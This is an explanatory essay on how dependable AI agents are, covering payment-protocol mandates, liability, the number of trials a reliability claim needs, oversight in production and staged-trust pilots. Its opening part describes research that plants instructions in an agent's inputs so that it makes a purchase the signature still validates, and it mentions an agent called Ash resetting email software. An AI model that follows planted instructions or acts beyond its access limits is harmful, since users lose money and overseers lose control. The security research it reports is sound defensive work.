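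Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records a purchase in digitally signed mandates, and the signatures reveal any later change. If someone raises a fare from €420 to €620 after signing, the signature no longer matches. But the signature is valid if a planted instruction led the agent to choose the €620 flight in the first place, and it could also have been valid for the second snowboard in *Project Deal*.

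Researchers have examined this gap by attacking AP2. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) built a version with four agents, for shopping, selling, processing payments and storing the user's payment details, and tested it with planted instructions. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, 2026) analysed a later version that fixes some of the earlier weaknesses, but whose mandates still don't protect the messages and tool results that shape a purchase before signing. No complete public deployment was available, so Aviv used a test system. The five demonstrations covered all eight threats rated high-risk and ways to reduce them. The tests are evidence of what can go wrong, but they cannot show how often real customers would lose money.

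*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which produces proof of what the user authorised. This proof helps settle disputes after a purchase but does not prevent a bad purchase. A method called ZTRV ties each mandate to the circumstances in which the agent uses it and adds only about 3.8 milliseconds of delay, but its designers say planted instructions remain an open problem.

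Liability rules determine who pays when the other measures fail. After Ash reset the email software, the blame could have fallen on the researcher who asked for it, the owner who had set no access limits, the developers of OpenClaw or the company that trained the model. Shapira and colleagues ask who should be responsible but don't answer. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests liability rules, insurance and purchasing standards to give companies a reason to prevent harm, but these proposals are untested. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic wrote that legal frameworks for agents that trade on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". Existing rules on contracts and refunds may still help with ordinary purchases, but someone who gives an agent a payment card should find out beforehand whether the agent's provider, the card company or the seller would refund a mistaken purchase.

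## Dependability: the standard to meet and three views on reaching it

The user first has to decide how many of an agent's mistakes are acceptable, no matter who bears the consequences. An agent is dependable for a given use if it is reliable enough for that use. The standard is higher when mistakes are serious or irreversible, or when no person checks the work before it takes effect. An agent can therefore be dependable for finding flights but not for paying for them.

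### A coding assistant and a payment agent

Suppose a coding assistant gets 10% of its changes wrong. A programmer reads every change, runs the tests and catches 95% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 are wrong and five get through. If each of those costs €50 to find and reverse, the total loss is €250.

Now suppose an agent buys flights with the same 10% failure rate and nobody checks its work. Out of 1,000 bookings, 100 are wrong, and if each wastes €420, the loss is €42,000. To cut the loss to €250, the agent would have to be right 99.94% of the time. This comparison doesn't count the time the programmer has to spend to use the less reliable agent.

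Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants became so popular despite their imperfect reliability because humans review their work. Members of the same group estimated in Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to a US standards agency, that agents working alone in critical infrastructure would probably need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability ("three to five nines"). In March 2026 they judged that no agent came close to that level.

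Some older industries set much stricter targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. IEC 61508, an international standard for industrial safety systems, has four levels. At the strictest, SIL 4, a system that acts only in an emergency may fail once in every 10,000 to 100,000 times it is needed. Rabanser and colleagues list only the stricter end of that range. These targets cover dangerous failures, so they can't be compared directly with an agent's overall success rate.

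### How many trials it takes

If an agent fails at a rate f and its trials are independent, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. To support a standard with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough trials that an agent just below the standard would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. This requires n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − f) trials, or roughly 3/f.

| Reliability to support | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time for the failure-free trials at ten a day |
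|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 300 | about 470 | 1 month |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 | 10 months |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 | about 47,000 | 8 years |
| 99.999% | about 300,000 | about 470,000 | 82 years |

An agent has to be much better than the standard to be likely to pass. One that is right 99.9% of the time has only a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. A user who takes one trip a month would need 25 years to collect 300 trials, so in practice the evidence has to come from a company with many customers.

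The trials must also be independent. Running 30 requests ten times each does not give 300 independent trials if the agent keeps failing on the same requests. If success depended entirely on the task, a perfect record on five runs of each of the Princeton study's 26 airline tasks would count as only 26 trials, and the true failure rate could still be 11%. The requests must also resemble those the agent will handle later, since 300 trials on weekend trips to Lisbon provide little evidence about a trip that ends in Porto.

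Nobody could test an aircraft for the three billion failure-free hours that this method would require. Engineers instead combine tests with an analysis of how each part can fail, and add independent backups. This is much harder for a language model, because inspecting its billions of weights does not yet reveal all the ways it can fail.

### Why an update can void the record

A test record applies to the whole system that produced it, including the model, the scaffold, the tools and any other agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that a newer model can break a working agent because developers have fitted the instructions and tests to the old model's behaviour. Some teams had to keep old models running alongside new ones. The Princeton researchers also warn that newer models are not always more reliable, and recommend retesting at regular intervals.

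A new partner agent can have the same effect even if the user's own system doesn't change. Suppose an airline replaces its agent with one that quotes fares per person instead of for the whole group. The booker may then make the €210 mistake for the first time after 3,000 correct bookings.

The more agents a system has, the sooner its record goes out of date. If four agents run on different models and each model changes every two months, the system changes about every 15 days. The developer would need 200 bookings a day to complete 3,000 trials between changes. If all four models were updated at once, the system would go two months between changes, and 50 bookings a day would be enough. The developer could also run old requests through the new version and ask people to check only the results that differ. That would catch many new faults, but only on requests like the old ones.

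### How people use agents now

Most organisations make agents dependable by limiting what they can do. Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents between July and October 2025, and analysed 86 systems in use or on trial. Of the 60 systems with data on steps, 68% took at most about ten before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. People checked the output in 74% of the systems with data on evaluation.

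The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which had fixed the order of their agent's steps in advance. One agent that helps doctors get approval from health insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but cannot change the order. Another team's agent could diagnose faults and write reports but not change the live system. Fifteen of the 20 had no formal benchmark. Many participants came from the researchers' own networks, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

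Users tend to give agents more freedom as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to watch for problems instead of approving each step in advance.

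Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, with less involvement on the most complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%). Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. Anthropic used a model to make these judgements, without data on any checks that customers carried out elsewhere. A task can also be risky even if few of its steps are irreversible. If a booking takes 40 steps and only the payment is irreversible, the payment is just 2.5% of the steps, but it can lose the user's money.

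More recent data suggest that people cannot keep up with the work agents do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each instruction led to an average of around ten actions and sometimes over 100. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents were working six hours for every hour an Anthropic employee worked. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half their working week. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions came from agents waiting for a person.

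One response is to let software approve an agent's actions. In August 2026, Vorwerck announced in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude Code would no longer ask the user to approve every command by default. A classifier now checks each action and blocks those that look harmful. This saves time, but a user who relies on it needs to know how often the classifier misses a harmful action. People miss things too. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped an agent's reasoning or gave up reading it because there was too much.

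Companies are using more agents without necessarily trusting them more. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from large organisations reported expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Yet *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 technology workers in which most organisations still limited what agents could do alone. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes two surveys of companies that use autonomous agents. In July, 75% let agents change live systems based on automated checks alone, or planned to within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Such a large drop in one month may be partly due to differences in who responded.

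### A prescribing pilot that loosens in stages

An organisation can also start with close supervision and relax it as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. The last column of the table shows what could be concluded, with 95% confidence, from a record with no errors.

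| Patients | What a physician does | Failure rate that an error-free record would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it | Above about 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each prescription afterwards | Above about 0.6% |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Later reviews can detect harm and limit it, but only the first stage can prevent it. After the 500th patient, problems could also go unnoticed for a long time. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, they would need about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

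The figures in the table hold only if physicians notice every mistake and later patients resemble earlier ones. The first 500 patients might include few with an unusual difficulty, such as a pregnancy that rules out some acne creams. Nolla's system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which limits the harm from a wrong choice, so the same record would not justify letting it prescribe heart medication.

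*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends this general approach, in which agents that have demonstrated reliability need approval less often and risky or irreversible actions get more checks. By that principle, the rules should state not only a patient count but also how many errors would return the system to an earlier stage, and whether a model update restarts the count.

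The booker in the Lisbon example could earn trust in the same way. To buy the €420 non-refundable flights without asking, it needs to be right about 98.8% of the time, the break-even rate from the earlier example. About 250 bookings without a mistake would support the claim that it meets that rate. Until then, it could make refundable bookings without asking and check with the user about the rest.

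### Will more capable models be reliable enough?

Staged trust works only if agents eventually become good enough to need less supervision. One view is that this will happen without special effort as models become more capable. An agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that today's agents are far from perfect.

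The case for this view also depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, and an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Each extra nine of reliability on tasks of a given length would then require a horizon ten times as long, which would take about a year to reach. Starting from a 27-hour horizon, agents would complete one-hour tasks 99% of the time in about five months, 99.9% in 17 months and 99.99% in 29 months.

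Some evidence suggests that more capable agents already need less help. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. But the employees were also gaining experience with the agent, and some may have intervened less because they were paying less attention.

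The best objection is that some failures are unrelated to task length, so longer horizons may not remove them. These failures probably explain why METR's 80% horizons are so short. An agent that fails 2% of the time for such reasons will never reach 99% success, however long its horizon becomes. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

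Defenders can reply that some lag is expected. Outcome consistency tends to be lowest when an agent succeeds about half the time, so it may improve quickly only once accuracy is high. Rabanser and colleagues note that reliability would reach 100% in three years if it kept rising at its recent rate, but they reject that forecast because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. Even so, progress need not be slow. The calculation from METR's trend also treats each nine as equally hard, and it still gives one more nine a year.

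A developer could test this view by giving each new model the same kinds of simple purchase several thousand times. If time horizons kept growing while the failure rate stayed at 1%, that would be strong evidence against the view.

### Does reliability need its own targets and institutions?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers need to work on reliability separately from accuracy, because two agents with the same accuracy can differ in how safely people can use them. They add that calibration and rule-following have improved much more than consistency and discrimination, which suggests to them that developers have trained models for the first pair but not the second. They also argue that critical uses need reliability so close to 100% that general progress is unlikely to be enough.

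The second premise is the weakest. Developers keep their training methods private, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistency and discrimination may simply be harder to improve. Still, Hathidara's small experiment showed that training a model to predict its own failures can improve discrimination, so targeted work can help, at least in simple settings.

The Princeton group also wants institutions like those in aviation. An organisation would set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before leaving a test environment. The minimums would be higher for an agent that handles payments than for an internal research assistant. Companies would report failures to a shared system, as pilots do through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, so that others could learn from the failures. The group wants the US standards agency NIST to develop common tests and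 guidance for particular uses such as healthcare and finance.

Legal responsibility can give companies a reason to take part. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer.

An important objection is that aviation's methods suit products that change slowly and do a well-defined job. A model can change before anyone has finished testing it, and users can ask an agent for almost anything. Companies might also train agents to score well on the tests without making them more dependable.

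The Princeton group can reply that a certificate could cover one version of a system for one narrow use, as Utah's pilot does, and expire when the system changes. Incident reports are useful even when the product keeps changing, because they show which kinds of failure recur. Rabanser and colleagues also warn against treating high scores as proof that an agent is safe. They want reliability tests to accompany human oversight, not replace it.

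Targeted training would look unnecessary if models trained only for general ability improved in consistency and discrimination as quickly as in accuracy. Researchers could check this only if developers disclosed what they train for. The case for institutions would be weaker if agents that had passed reliability tests caused as many incidents as agents that had not, when doing the same kind and amount of work.

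### Do present architectures have a limit?

Some researchers think no amount of training will make today's kind of language model dependable enough. One reason is LeCun's argument that errors compound with every token. He favours systems that learn a model of the world, use it to predict the effects of possible actions and then choose a plan. The growth in time horizons since 2023 counts against a strong version of his argument, because the models still generate one token at a time. He could reply that tools and outside checks account for much of that growth. A model that became steadily more reliable on long tasks without tools or outside checks would be evidence against that reply.

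The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks generalise poorly beyond the kinds of example they were trained on, so unusual cases will keep causing failures. In 2023 he and Douglas Lenat proposed combining language models with Cyc, a program that reasons logically from facts and rules written by people. McCoy and colleagues found that models do better on more probable text, which gives Marcus some support, but the effect was weaker in the reasoning model they tested and may keep shrinking. His claim would be hard to defend if agents of the present design passed thousands of trials on requests chosen to be unlike their training data.

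Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, offer a mathematical argument:

1. For an input of N tokens, a standard language model performs roughly N² × d operations, where d is how many numbers represent each token. The amount does not depend on what the input asks. A small Llama model performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token input, whether it is about renewable energy or algebra.
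2. Some tasks need more operations than that. In 1965 Hartmanis and Stearns proved that, with enough extra time, a computer can solve problems it could not solve before.
3. A model therefore cannot correctly carry out a task whose work grows as n³ or faster, where n is the size of the problem and is smaller than N.
4. A second agent on a similar model has the same limit, so in general it cannot check the first agent's answer to such a task.

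Sikka and Sikka illustrate the last step with the claim that a certain route is the shortest through 20 cities. Checking this claim by brute force means comparing the route with roughly 10¹⁷ others.

The main problem with the argument is that step 1 counts the operations for only one output token. A model that writes out its working repeats the calculation for every token. By Sikka and Sikka's own way of counting, writing N tokens takes about N³ × d operations, which is enough in principle for many of the tasks they consider impossible. The limit also has little relevance to problems of ordinary size. Multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices by the standard method takes a million multiplications, while the small Llama model performs over 100,000 times as many operations to produce one token.

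Step 3 has another gap, because Hartmanis and Stearns proved only that some problems need more time. A task with a slow method may also have a faster one. Matrix multiplication, one of Sikka and Sikka's examples, has methods whose running time grows more slowly than n³. Suzuki and colleagues warn that theorems based on diagonalization need careful interpretation before anyone draws practical conclusions from them. Hartmanis and Stearns's theorem and the proof that hallucination is inevitable both rely on diagonalization.

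Sikka and Sikka anticipate the point about written reasoning, replying that each step has the same limit and that models have far too few reasoning tokens for many complex tasks. They cite a study by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on harder versions of the Towers of Hanoi. Any fixed number of tokens is too small for some task, but the same is true of any computer with limited time. Meyerson and colleagues' voting method has also since completed more than a million moves of that puzzle.

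Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one can alone. An agent can also write and run a program for a heavy calculation. Their argument is therefore about a single model without tools. If such a model correctly solved larger and larger n³ problems by writing out more steps, that would be clear evidence against their argument.

Even if the argument were sound, the limit would not matter for most bookings, because checking them takes little calculation. A checker that gets a simple total wrong has some other fault, which the developer would have to find by testing.
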